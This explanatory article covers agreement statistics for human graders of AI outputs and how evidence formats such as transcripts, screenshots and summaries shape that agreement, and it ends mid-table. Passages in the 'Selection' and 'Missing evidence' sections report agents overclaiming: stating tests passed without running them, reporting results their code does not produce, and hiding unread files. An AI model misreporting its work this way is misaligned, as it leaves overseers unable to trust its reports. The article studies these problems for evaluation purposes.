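# Agreement among human graders of AI outputs: how it depends on what they are shown

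## What does it mean for graders to agree, and how is agreement measured?

Agreement among graders is the degree to which people who score the same work independently give it the same scores. Researchers in medicine, psychology and linguistics have measured it for decades because much of their data comes from human judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a linguist's label for a sentence. Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) now relies on human judgement too. Companies and researchers ask people to grade chatbot answers, the files that AI systems produce, and the runs of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. A grader usually works from a multi-part rubric, scoring its items one by one. The grader may see a full transcript of the run, a set of screenshots, a video, a short summary, or only the finished product.

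Two careful graders often give the same work different scores. How often this happens may depend on the work, the rubric and what the graders saw. Separating these influences requires a measure of agreement, and the common measures can give very different numbers for the same set of scores.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest direct flight from Toronto to Lisbon on a certain date and enter it in a spreadsheet. Two graders, Ana and Ben, score the same run on five items.

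| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet contains a flight on the right date | Pass | Pass |
| The flight is the cheapest direct one | Pass | Pass |
| The agent compared at least two websites | Pass | Fail |
| The agent bought nothing without permission | Pass | Pass |
| The closing message to the user is clear | Fail | Pass |

Ana and Ben both give the run four out of five, but they gave the same score on only three of the five items, which a reader who sees only the totals would miss. The items also differ in kind. Whether the flight is the cheapest is an outcome item, since it concerns the goal of the task. Whether the agent compared websites is a process item, since it concerns how the agent did the work. The clarity of the closing message is a subjective item, since the rubric does not define how clear is clear enough and Ana and Ben each have to supply part of the standard.

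One run is too little to measure agreement, so a proper study has both graders score many runs and compares their scores on each item across those runs.

### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which the graders give the same score:

Aₒ = (number of outputs with matching scores) / (number of outputs)

With more than two graders, researchers usually count the pairs of graders who agree. If two graders pass an output and a third fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that output is 0.33. The group's raw agreement is the average over all outputs.

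Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it does not allow fair comparisons between studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of categories and on how common each one is. Two people who assigned "pass" or "fail" by tossing coins would agree on half of the outputs, while with three equally likely categories they would agree on only a third. If 95% of outputs deserve a pass, and two people pass outputs at that rate without looking at them, both will pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the outputs and both will fail another 0.25%, for a total agreement of 90.5%. Two graders who read the outputs and had a raw agreement of 90% on such a sample would be doing slightly worse than chance.

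### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the chance part. It is the agreement that the graders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the sum, over all categories, of the share of outputs the first grader put in that category multiplied by the share the second grader put there. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

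Artstein and Poesio illustrate kappa with two people who sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so raw agreement is 0.70. One of them labels 30% of the utterances as statements and the other labels 40%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached, which is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

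This form of kappa is suited to studies where the same two graders score every output using unordered categories. Because the calculation uses how often each grader gives each score, the result is specific to those two people. If one is lenient and the other strict, the agreement expected by chance is lower, and kappa comes out a little higher than it would if the same number of disagreements ran equally in both directions. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend a coefficient that pools everyone's scores when the aim is to learn how reliable the scoring procedure would be with other graders. They add that the difference between the coefficients is usually small and shrinks as the number of graders grows.

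For three or more graders, the usual choice for unordered categories is Fleiss's kappa, which pools the scores. Many studies that report "kappa" for a group of graders have computed Fleiss's version, so readers have to check which one a paper used.

### How prevalence changes kappa

Prevalence, or how common a score is in the sample, strongly affects kappa. If two graders mark the same 100 outputs pass or fail and disagree on 8, 4 in each direction, their kappa depends on how the other 92 divide between passes and fails.

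| | Balanced sample | Mostly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 46 | 90 |
| Both graders fail | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first grader passes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second grader passes | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the balanced sample, each grader passes half of the outputs, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. In the sample of mostly passes, each grader passes 94 outputs and fails 6. Chance agreement rises to 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.113, and kappa falls to 0.29.

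Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, though statisticians have called this a paradox and some treat it as a flaw in kappa. They take reliability to be the ability to tell categories apart. When almost everything passes, a grader who passed every output without reading it would still agree with a colleague most of the time, so the better test is whether graders agree on the rare category, which here is failures. In the example, each grader failed six outputs, and the other grader also failed only two of those six. That share, one third, is close to the kappa of 0.29, and Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that the two are always close when failures and disagreements are both rare.

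This is a good argument when an evaluation is meant to catch failures, but it has limits. Artstein and Poesio themselves point out that graders of a lopsided sample may be right about nearly every output and still get a low kappa. The value also depends heavily on a handful of cases. If the graders had jointly failed four outputs and jointly passed 88, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would be 0.46 instead of 0.29.

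An alternative coefficient, S, sets chance agreement at the level expected if scores were split equally between the categories. S is 0.84 for both samples in the table. But adding a category that nobody uses raises S. An unused "partly met" option in the rubric, for example, would raise it from 0.84 to 0.88 without changing any score. The safest course is to publish the full table of counts along with raw agreement and kappa, so that readers can see which situation applies.

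Prevalence matters when comparing kappa between presentation formats. If graders who see only a summary pass more outputs than graders who see the transcript, kappa can differ between the two groups even when both have the same number of disagreements. The same problem affects comparisons between studies, which also use different outputs.

Kappa fails when one or both graders never vary their scores. If both give every output the same score, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. If only one grader never varies, kappa is exactly 0, however high the raw agreement. *Feasibility, Interrater Reliability and Internal Consistency of the German Environmental Audit Tool*, a study of a long checklist for care environments, reported no kappa for nine items because one or both raters always chose the same answer. For the 63 items with a kappa, values ranged from below zero (six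 items) to above 0.80 (eight items), a spread that a single figure for the whole checklist would have hidden.

A kappa pooled across rubric items can be high even when the graders' scores do not distinguish one run from another. Suppose every run passes the first item of a two-item rubric and fails the second. Graders who agree on all of this have a pooled kappa of 1, although they have agreed only that one item is easy and the other hard. It is better to compute a coefficient for each item across runs, and a separate one for the total.

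### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa needs two graders and a complete set of scores. Many AI evaluations have neither, because they draw on a changing pool of graders who each score only some of the outputs. Krippendorff's alpha suits this situation. As Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, it works with any number of graders, with missing scores, and with categories, ranks or numbers. The formula uses disagreement in place of agreement:

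α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same output. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data set, whichever outputs they belong to. If scores for the same output differ as much as scores picked at random, alpha is 0.

Krippendorff's smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who judge ten items as 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Their twenty scores consist of fourteen 0s and six 1s. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is the probability that two scores drawn at random from the twenty differ, which is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or about 0.10, because the observers' 60% agreement is only slightly above the 56% expected by chance.

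When scores have an order, alpha also accounts for how far apart they are. For unordered categories, the disagreement between two scores is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers on an evenly spaced scale, it is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. For ranks, it depends on how many scores in the data lie between the two. Krippendorff gives an example in which four observers score twelve units, with seven of the 48 scores missing. One unit has only a single score, which is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. For the remaining 40 scores, alpha is 0.74 if they are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring scores.

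The same set of scores can yield a coefficient anywhere from 0.74 to 0.85 depending on the type of scale assumed, so researchers should decide which type they have before they compute it. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for two graders, raises the same issue because the researcher chooses how heavily each kind of disagreement counts.

Evaluators often merge the categories of a four- or five-point scale into pass and fail, which can also change kappa. According to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, kappa tends to rise when researchers combine neighbouring categories on an ordered scale, because most errors fall in a category next to the true one, and tends to fall when they combine unordered categories. A higher kappa after a rubric moves to pass and fail is therefore weak evidence that the graders have improved.

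### The intraclass correlation

Rubric totals and ratings on a long scale call for a measure that treats scores as quantities. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that is due to real differences between outputs:

ICC = σ²(outputs) / [σ²(outputs) + σ²(graders) + σ²(error)]

σ²(graders) is the variance from some graders being stricter overall than others, and σ²(error) is the remaining variance. This formula is the absolute-agreement form of the ICC. Leaving out σ²(graders) gives the consistency form, which ignores differences in strictness.

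The two forms of the ICC can give very different values. Suppose one grader scores four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Raw agreement is zero. The consistency ICC is 1.00, because the second grader always adds one point, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. If the purpose is to rank AI systems and both graders score all of them, consistency may be enough. If a system has to reach a fixed pass mark, absolute agreement is the right form, because a grader's strictness can affect whether the system passes.

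In practice researchers estimate the ICC from an analysis of variance, a standard method for splitting the variation in data by its source. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms. When the same k graders score all n outputs, the absolute-agreement form for one grader is:

ICC = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSC − MSE)]

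MSR, MSC and MSE are the mean squares for outputs, graders and residual error. When every output has a different set of graders, researchers use a "one-way" form, which combines grader strictness and error into one term because they can't be separated from the data. The one-way form generally gives a lower value. Koo and Li ask authors to name the exact form they used, since "ICC = 0.80" alone could refer to any of the ten forms.

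One choice among these forms is especially easy to overlook. An ICC can describe the scores of a single grader or the average score of several. Averages are more reliable, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

ICC(average of k) = k × ICC(one) / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC(one)]

Suppose the ICC for one grader is 0.30. Then 30% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between outputs, and the other 70% is noise. Averaging three graders' scores leaves the real part at 30 but reduces the noise to a third of 70, or 23.3, so the ICC becomes 30 / 53.3 = 0.56. With ten graders, the noise drops to 7 and the ICC becomes 30 / 37 = 0.81.

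So a study can correctly report 0.81 for graders who hardly agree individually. That figure is appropriate if the evaluation will always use the average of ten graders, but misleading if a single grader will score each output. Koo and Li advise researchers to choose the form that matches how the scores will be used. The formula also assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If all ten misread a rubric item in the same way, averaging their scores will not remove the mistake.

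The ICC is as sensitive to the sample as kappa is. For example, two graders might score ten outputs from 1 to 5, both giving a 4 to eight of them. On each of the other two, one grader gives a 4 and the other a 5. Raw agreement is 80%, the graders' scores never differ by more than a point, and the ICC is slightly below zero. If the two disagreements stay the same but the eight matching scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5, raw agreement is still 80% but the ICC is 0.96. The graders are equally careful in both cases. The ICC is lower in the first because the outputs hardly differ, so there is almost no real variance for the scores to reflect.

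Koo and Li warn that a low ICC may reflect this lack of variety, and they suggest using at least 30 varied cases and at least three raters. Varied cases will be harder to find as AI systems improve and more of their outputs score near the top of the scale. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a similar effect in benchmarks: a test with high overall reliability may no longer separate the best models once they can solve nearly every question.

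### Matching the coefficient to the design

The choice of agreement coefficient depends on which graders scored which items and on the type of scale they used. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) offers a guide to this choice for evaluations of AI agents. The guide follows a survey in which 26 of 55 papers reported no chance-corrected statistic. The table below combines Caban's recommendations with those of Krippendorff and of Koo and Li.

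| Design | Type of score | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same two graders score every output | Unordered categories, including pass/fail | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two graders score every output | Ordered categories | Weighted kappa, or alpha for ranks |
| A fixed number of graders per output, possibly different people | Unordered categories | Fleiss's kappa, or alpha |
| The number of graders varies, or scores are missing | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |
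| Two or more graders score every output | Totals or long numerical scales | ICC, with its form stated |

Researchers can apply all of these formulas to a machine judge, an AI system that scores outputs, by replacing one person's scores with the machine's. Kappa then measures how closely the machine reproduces the remaining human grader's scores, not how well two people would agree on the same outputs.

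### How high is high enough?

The most popular scale for judging whether a kappa is good comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch introduced these labels to describe agreement consistently in one worked example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists put 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients in the same class. The published counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" under these labels. Landis and Koch offered their divisions as benchmarks but called them "clearly arbitrary", and they presented no evidence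 that a kappa of 0.61 is sufficient for any particular purpose.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter and come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. An alpha of 0.800 or more counts as reliable, values between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative conclusions, and researchers should not rely on anything lower. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff described the lower boundary as "highly tentative and cautious" in 1980, and that by 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

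There are other scales, and the same number can get quite different labels depending on which is used. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists the labels of Landis and Koch beside a version by the statistician Douglas Altman. *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion*, a study of video analysis in rugby league, used a harsher scale by McHugh.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh | Krippendorff (for alpha) |
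|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Fair | Fair | Minimal | Too low |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Too low |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Good | Moderate | Too low |
| 0.75 | Substantial | Good | Moderate | Tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Very good | Strong | Reliable |

For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest the labels "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above 0.9. They recommend applying the labels to the 95% confidence interval rather than the single estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.93 has an interval from 0.88 to 0.97, so it should be described as "good to excellent". This advice is also sensible for AI evaluations, where the sample of double-graded outputs is often small.

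Caban goes further and calls it a category error to judge AI evaluations by the scale of Landis and Koch. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Setting stricter thresholds for more consequential uses is reasonable, but these numbers are also conventions. In the prevalence example, the same two graders, with the same eight disagreements, are rated "almost perfect" on one sample and "fair" on another, so no fixed threshold suits every sample.

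### Agreement is not correctness

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is how consistent the scores are, and not validity, which is whether the scores capture what they are supposed to. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always reads two degrees too high.

Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for valid grading. Artstein and Poesio write that if graders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scoring scheme does not suit the material. But consistent graders may share a prejudice or may have seen the same misleading evidence. Caban makes the latter point about graders who watch agents deal with simulated customers. If the simulation is unrealistic, the graders can agree perfectly about performances that would never occur with real people.

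High agreement can also come from the way a study was run. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's conditions for a fair test, which require at least three people, chosen by stated criteria, to work independently, following written instructions that do not change during the study. Graders who discuss hard cases before submitting their scores will agree more, but their agreement no longer shows what other graders would do with the same rubric. Long-standing colleagues may also agree because of shared background that is not in the instructions.

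Ana and Ben both passed the item on the cheapest flight. Suppose they had worked from a summary in which the agent reported that it had found the lowest fare, when another airline was selling a direct ticket for forty dollars less. They would agree completely on that item, and both scores would be wrong. Someone would have to look up the fares to find the mistake, because no agreement coefficient could reveal it.

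## How can the format of the evidence change agreement?

Graders can score only what the evidence shows, and every format leaves something out. If Ana and Ben had seen only the finished spreadsheet, they could still have looked up whether its flight was the cheapest, but they would have had to guess whether the agent compared two websites. With the full transcript, they could have checked the comparison too, if they found the right lines.

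### What each format keeps and loses

| Presentation format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs | How pages looked, and any reasoning that the system doesn't write out |
| Action log | The agent's actions in order | The reasons for them, and often their results |
| All screenshots | What was on the screen at each step | Events between shots, text further down the page, reasons |
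| Selected screenshots | The moments that somebody chose | Everything else, including later steps that undid earlier ones |
| Video | Timing and movement on the screen | Reasons and background work, and graders can't search it |
| Summary by a person or a model | The main events as the writer understood them | Whatever the writer omitted or got wrong |
| Finished file or live page | The product itself, which graders can test | How the agent made it and, for a live page, how it looked at the time |

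The description of a transcript comes from *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems. Even a complete written record can differ from what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. When one participant used it to order food, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. For a later study, the researchers also had to retake some screenshots by hand, because the agent had captured a page before it loaded or had cited text without scrolling down to it.

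Someone who reads only an agent's finished report can't detect some serious failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research and write it up, describes agents reporting results that their own code doesn't produce, or methods that, according to their logs, they never ran.

Many studies combine formats. Reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had a list of actions, screenshots from before and after each one, changes of web address and the agent's final response. Graders for *AgentRewardBench* (2025) saw the agent's reasoning beside a screenshot with the relevant button or field marked, and graders for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) could also play a video. Graders described as working from screenshots may therefore have seen quite different evidence in different studies.

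### Missing evidence

When a format leaves out information needed to grade a rubric item, graders have to decide how to score the item without it, and they may decide differently. If Ana and Ben see only the spreadsheet, Ana might pass the item that forbids buying anything without permission because she sees no sign of a purchase, while Ben might fail it because nothing proves that there wasn't one. A rule such as "fail the item if the evidence doesn't settle it" would make them agree, although they would know no more about the run.

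Graders can disagree even when they read full text records. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had AI agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that occasionally returned a wrong value. Two graders independently read 40 of the runs, with the correct answers supplied and the calculator's errors marked. They agreed in all 40 cases about whether the final answer was right, but in only 30 about whether the agent had verified its work (kappa = 0.29).

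The same two graders also judged, for individual calculator errors, whether the agent had quietly replaced the wrong value with the right one. They agreed on 24 of 42 events (kappa 0.17). If the calculator returns 29 and the agent continues with 30, the agent may have noticed the error or may just have worked out the sum itself. Where the surrounding steps contained no text, the graders split or answered "unclear". Missing text doesn't explain every disagreement, though. In eight of the 18, one grader counted an event that the definition of a quiet replacement excluded because the agent had repeated the same calculation.

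Graders may also differ in how much of the available evidence they open. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, gave three graders exactly the same material as the machine judge, so that unequal information couldn't explain a disagreement between the graders and the judge.

### Overload

A full transcript has fewer gaps, but it may be too long to read with care. The AI Security Institute tested agents built on nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 runs, many with transcripts as long as a novel. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failed runs by search agents, the average run had 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. If that is about 50,000 words, reading one run would take more than three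 hours. The researchers considered reading each run from end to end "prohibitively slow" and had a model pick out passages for the graders to check.

Other evaluators have reached similar conclusions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several other organisations, calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large set. It suggests reading a sample, some in full and others only at the start and end. It also mentions using several graders, even for objective facts, to catch errors of attention. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends AI tools for finding problems in long runs. The abstract of *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, describes transcripts as "too large for consistent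 expert review".

These reports describe working experience and don't measure how much agreement falls. Some indirect evidence comes from studies in which graders look for the step where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students did this for failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two students worked on the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The length of the runs is only one possible reason. Picking a single step out of about 156 is demanding, and an error can have several plausible origins.

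In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three graders agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in one set of runs (Fleiss's kappa 0.91) and less well in a second set with longer runs (0.674). The comparison is rough because the second set also contained more code, and its figure is probably too high because it covers only runs on which at least two of the three graders agreed. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), two machine judges also agreed less with human graders as runs grew longer, one because it received too many screenshots and the other because it saw only the last one.

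Attention may also fade during a task. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a small formative study of software engineers, found that their engagement declined as a coding agent worked, and by the end they mostly checked the output and neglected the process behind it. They were using the agent, not grading it, so a paid grader with a rubric might do better. If graders do tire, grading should worsen most on process items about the later parts of long transcripts, and graders who tire at different points will miss different things.

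### Selection

Graders who rely on a summary depend on its writer's judgment of what matters, and the writer is often the agent itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports of coding agents with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. This may be an overestimate because the model that helped match claims to actions was more lenient than a human reader.

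Reports have to be shorter than logs, so a low percentage is not a fault in itself. Unsupported claims are a greater danger. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files without running any tests. Two graders who saw only the report would probably both pass an item on testing. Such reports seem to be common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading because they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

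An independent person or model can write a more honest summary, but still chooses what to include. If two graders start from the same highlighted passages, their agreement partly reflects the highlighting. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this effect by giving graders model-written summaries that described the agent's activity without judging what had gone wrong, and by requiring evidence from the original record for every answer.

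Selecting the relevant evidence for all graders can help them agree. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a machine judge agreed with human labels 89–97% of the time when it worked from extracted evidence and 58–72% when it worked from raw screenshots. Selection can also mislead if it is done poorly. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a machine judge gave too much credit for partial progress when it passed any item that at least one screenshot supported. Both results concern agreement between people and a machine, and a machine may respond to selection differently than a second person would.

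### Surface polish

Graders can come to think work is good because the file is tidy or the closing message is confident, and if they all do, they will agree. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. Six accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process looked reasonable. Four, including three of those six, accepted one because they could see supporting evidence, even though it didn't establish the answer.

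Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed something similar in programming. They asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a defect the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence ratings would therefore have been a poor way to find the missed defects.

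Polish doesn't always raise agreement, because some graders notice the defects it hides. In the same study, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%. A panel with both kinds of grader would often disagree about polished code that fails, while a panel of beginners would mostly agree that the code was fine.

### A model of missed failures

In a simple model, agreement can rise while graders catch fewer failures. Suppose a share p of runs contain a failure. Each of two graders independently notices a failure with probability d, and neither ever marks a good run as failed.

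Each grader then fails a share pd of the runs. The two disagree when exactly one of them notices a failure, which happens in 2pd(1 − d) of the runs. If they handed out the same number of fails at random, they would disagree in 2pd(1 − pd) of the runs. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these two quantities:

κ = 1 − (1 − d) / (1 − pd) = d(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

When half of the runs contain a failure, kappa is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 for graders who notice 90% of failures and 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 for graders who notice 60%.

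Now suppose that two other graders see only a summary of each run. The summaries plainly state half of the failures and omit the rest, and both graders notice every failure stated. They fail the same runs, so their kappa is 1. The table gives the expected results for 100 runs, of which 50 contain a failure.

| | Transcript, d = 0.9 | Transcript, d = 0.6 | Summary with half of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
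| Both graders notice the failure | 40.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Only one grader notices it | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| Neither grader notices it | 0.5 | 8 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 91% | 76% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Failures caught by one grader | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Failures caught by at least one of two | 99% | 84% | 50% |

The summary readers agree perfectly but miss half of the failures. The less attentive transcript readers have a kappa of only 0.43, yet each of them catches more failures than the summary readers do, and together they catch 84%. So higher agreement in one format doesn't show that the format is better or worse. In this model, summary readers have a kappa of 1 whether the summary includes 10% of the failures or all of them, and if it included all of them, they would do better than both groups of transcript readers.

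Real detection rates may well be nearer to 0.6 than to 0.9. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 39% of the hidden defects, though some may have noticed a defect and failed to fix it. In the work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the display and the tasks used with it. In the model, values of d from 0.39 to 0.65 give kappas from about 0.24 to 0.48.

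Here too, kappa depends on the share of runs that contain a failure. With d at 0.6, kappa is 0.57 if one run in ten contains a failure and 0.13 if nine in ten do.

The assumption that graders raise no false alarms has only slight support. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one person with a software background read 40 runs without knowing their outcomes and did not flag the successful ones. One careful reader is weak evidence, and for subjective items it may be unclear what would count as a false alarm. If each grader wrongly failed 10% of the good runs, the kappa of 0.43 would fall to 0.27.

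Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because some failures are easier to see than others. In the programming study, participants resolved 8% of the hidden defects on one task and 75% on another. If half of the failures are obvious to everyone and each grader notices any given one of the rest only 20% of the time, each grader still catches 60% of failures on average. But kappa rises from 0.43 to 0.81, and the share of failures that two graders catch together falls from 84% to 68%.

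If graders detected failures independently, we could estimate from their scores how many failures they had both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. With d at 0.6, each grader reports 30 failures and they have 18 in common, which gives an estimate of 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, the true number. For the two graders who read the summary, the estimate is 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, which wrongly implies that they missed none. Neither could have seen the other 25 failures, so counting those requires checking the runs against something outside the summary.

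## What happens when the same AI work is graded in different formats?

To measure directly how format affects agreement, researchers would need to have several graders score the same outputs in each format and calculate agreement separately for each format. Recent studies of AI work have not done this. Some changed what a machine judge saw, and others had people judge in two formats but published only combined results. The clearest comparison of formats with human graders comes from machine translation, where agreement depended more on how much text a single score had to cover than on how much text the graders saw.

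### Transcripts and reports about them

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) changed the format and kept the work the same, but their graders were two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rather than humans. Each model gave one of four labels to each of 10,000 conversations sampled from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The label was "visible" if something went wrong and the user reacted, "invisible" if something went wrong and the user didn't react, "mixed" if both kinds of failure occurred, and "none" if the conversation succeeded.

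The judges worked from the transcript, a short report about it, or both. To produce the reports, the two judges and a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tagged each conversation turn by turn from a list of 63 signals, such as the AI contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Each report listed the tags and marked the ones all three models agreed on.

| | Report only | Transcript only | Report and transcript |
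|---|---|---|---|
| Published kappa | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Published raw agreement | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Conversations given the same label (calculated) | about 88% | about 72% | about 83% |
| Ordinary Cohen's kappa (estimated) | about 0.80 | about 0.45 | about 0.70 |

The last two rows are calculated from Potts and Sudhof's figures for each label. Their raw agreement is an average over four yes-or-no decisions, one per label, which makes it look higher. If one judge chooses "invisible" and the other "none", they disagree about the conversation but still count as agreeing that it is neither "visible" nor "mixed". The published kappa pools the same decisions, which in effect treats the four labels as equally common, although "invisible" and "none" cover most conversations. Correcting for this lowers all three kappas and widens the gap between the report and the transcript.

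The report probably raised agreement because it gave both judges the same selection of evidence. One type of failure the judges could name was the "confidence trap", in which the AI presents wrong information with certainty and the user accepts it. Kappa for this type was 0.51 when the judges read transcripts and 0.92 when they read reports. But when the models tagged the conversations separately, kappa was only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence, the two signals closest to the confidence trap. So the models disagreed about what was in the conversations, but both judges then read the same record of that disagreement in the report and interpreted it similarly.

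The effect was largest for a type of failure called the "walkaway", a conversation that ends without a solution or a complaint. Kappa was 0.16 with transcripts and 0.81 with reports. For conversations that drifted off topic, kappa barely changed (0.28 and 0.32). For contradictions, kappa was highest when the judges had both the report and the transcript (0.65, compared with 0.54 with the report alone).

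The format also seems to have changed the verdicts. The judges appear to have labelled about 25% of conversations "none", meaning no failure, when they read transcripts and about 37% when they read reports, so they found more failures when they read the transcripts. These percentages are estimates. Kappa and raw agreement for a label together give the agreement expected by chance, which shows roughly how often the judges used that label. Either the reports left out real failures or the transcripts led to false alarms, and agreement between the judges doesn't show which.

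Potts and Sudhof used the report-only format to label 100,000 conversations because it produced the highest agreement. They wanted to study broad patterns, for which consistent labels are useful. They tried the transcript-only format first, so the other two formats may have benefited from better instructions.

### Code, a screenshot and a video

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine judge, Cookie, with people. Cookie evaluates web pages and apps built by AI models. It first examines the code and a screenshot of the page as it loads. An AI agent then uses the page as a visitor would, while the system records screenshots, video and sound. Cookie gives its final scores only after the session ends.

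To test the judge, the researchers had four models each build a page for 132 requests, 528 pages in all. Human graders scored each page's functionality and aesthetics against a rubric and ranked the four pages for each request by overall quality. The researchers used a ranking for overall quality because a pilot study had shown that people find it easier to tell which page is better than to give an absolute score. They then converted all the human and machine results into comparisons between two pages and counted how often the judge and the people preferred the same page or both declared a tie.

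| What the machine judge had | Functionality | Aesthetics | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 29.5% | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| Code and one screenshot | 32.1% | 36.5% | 56.7% |
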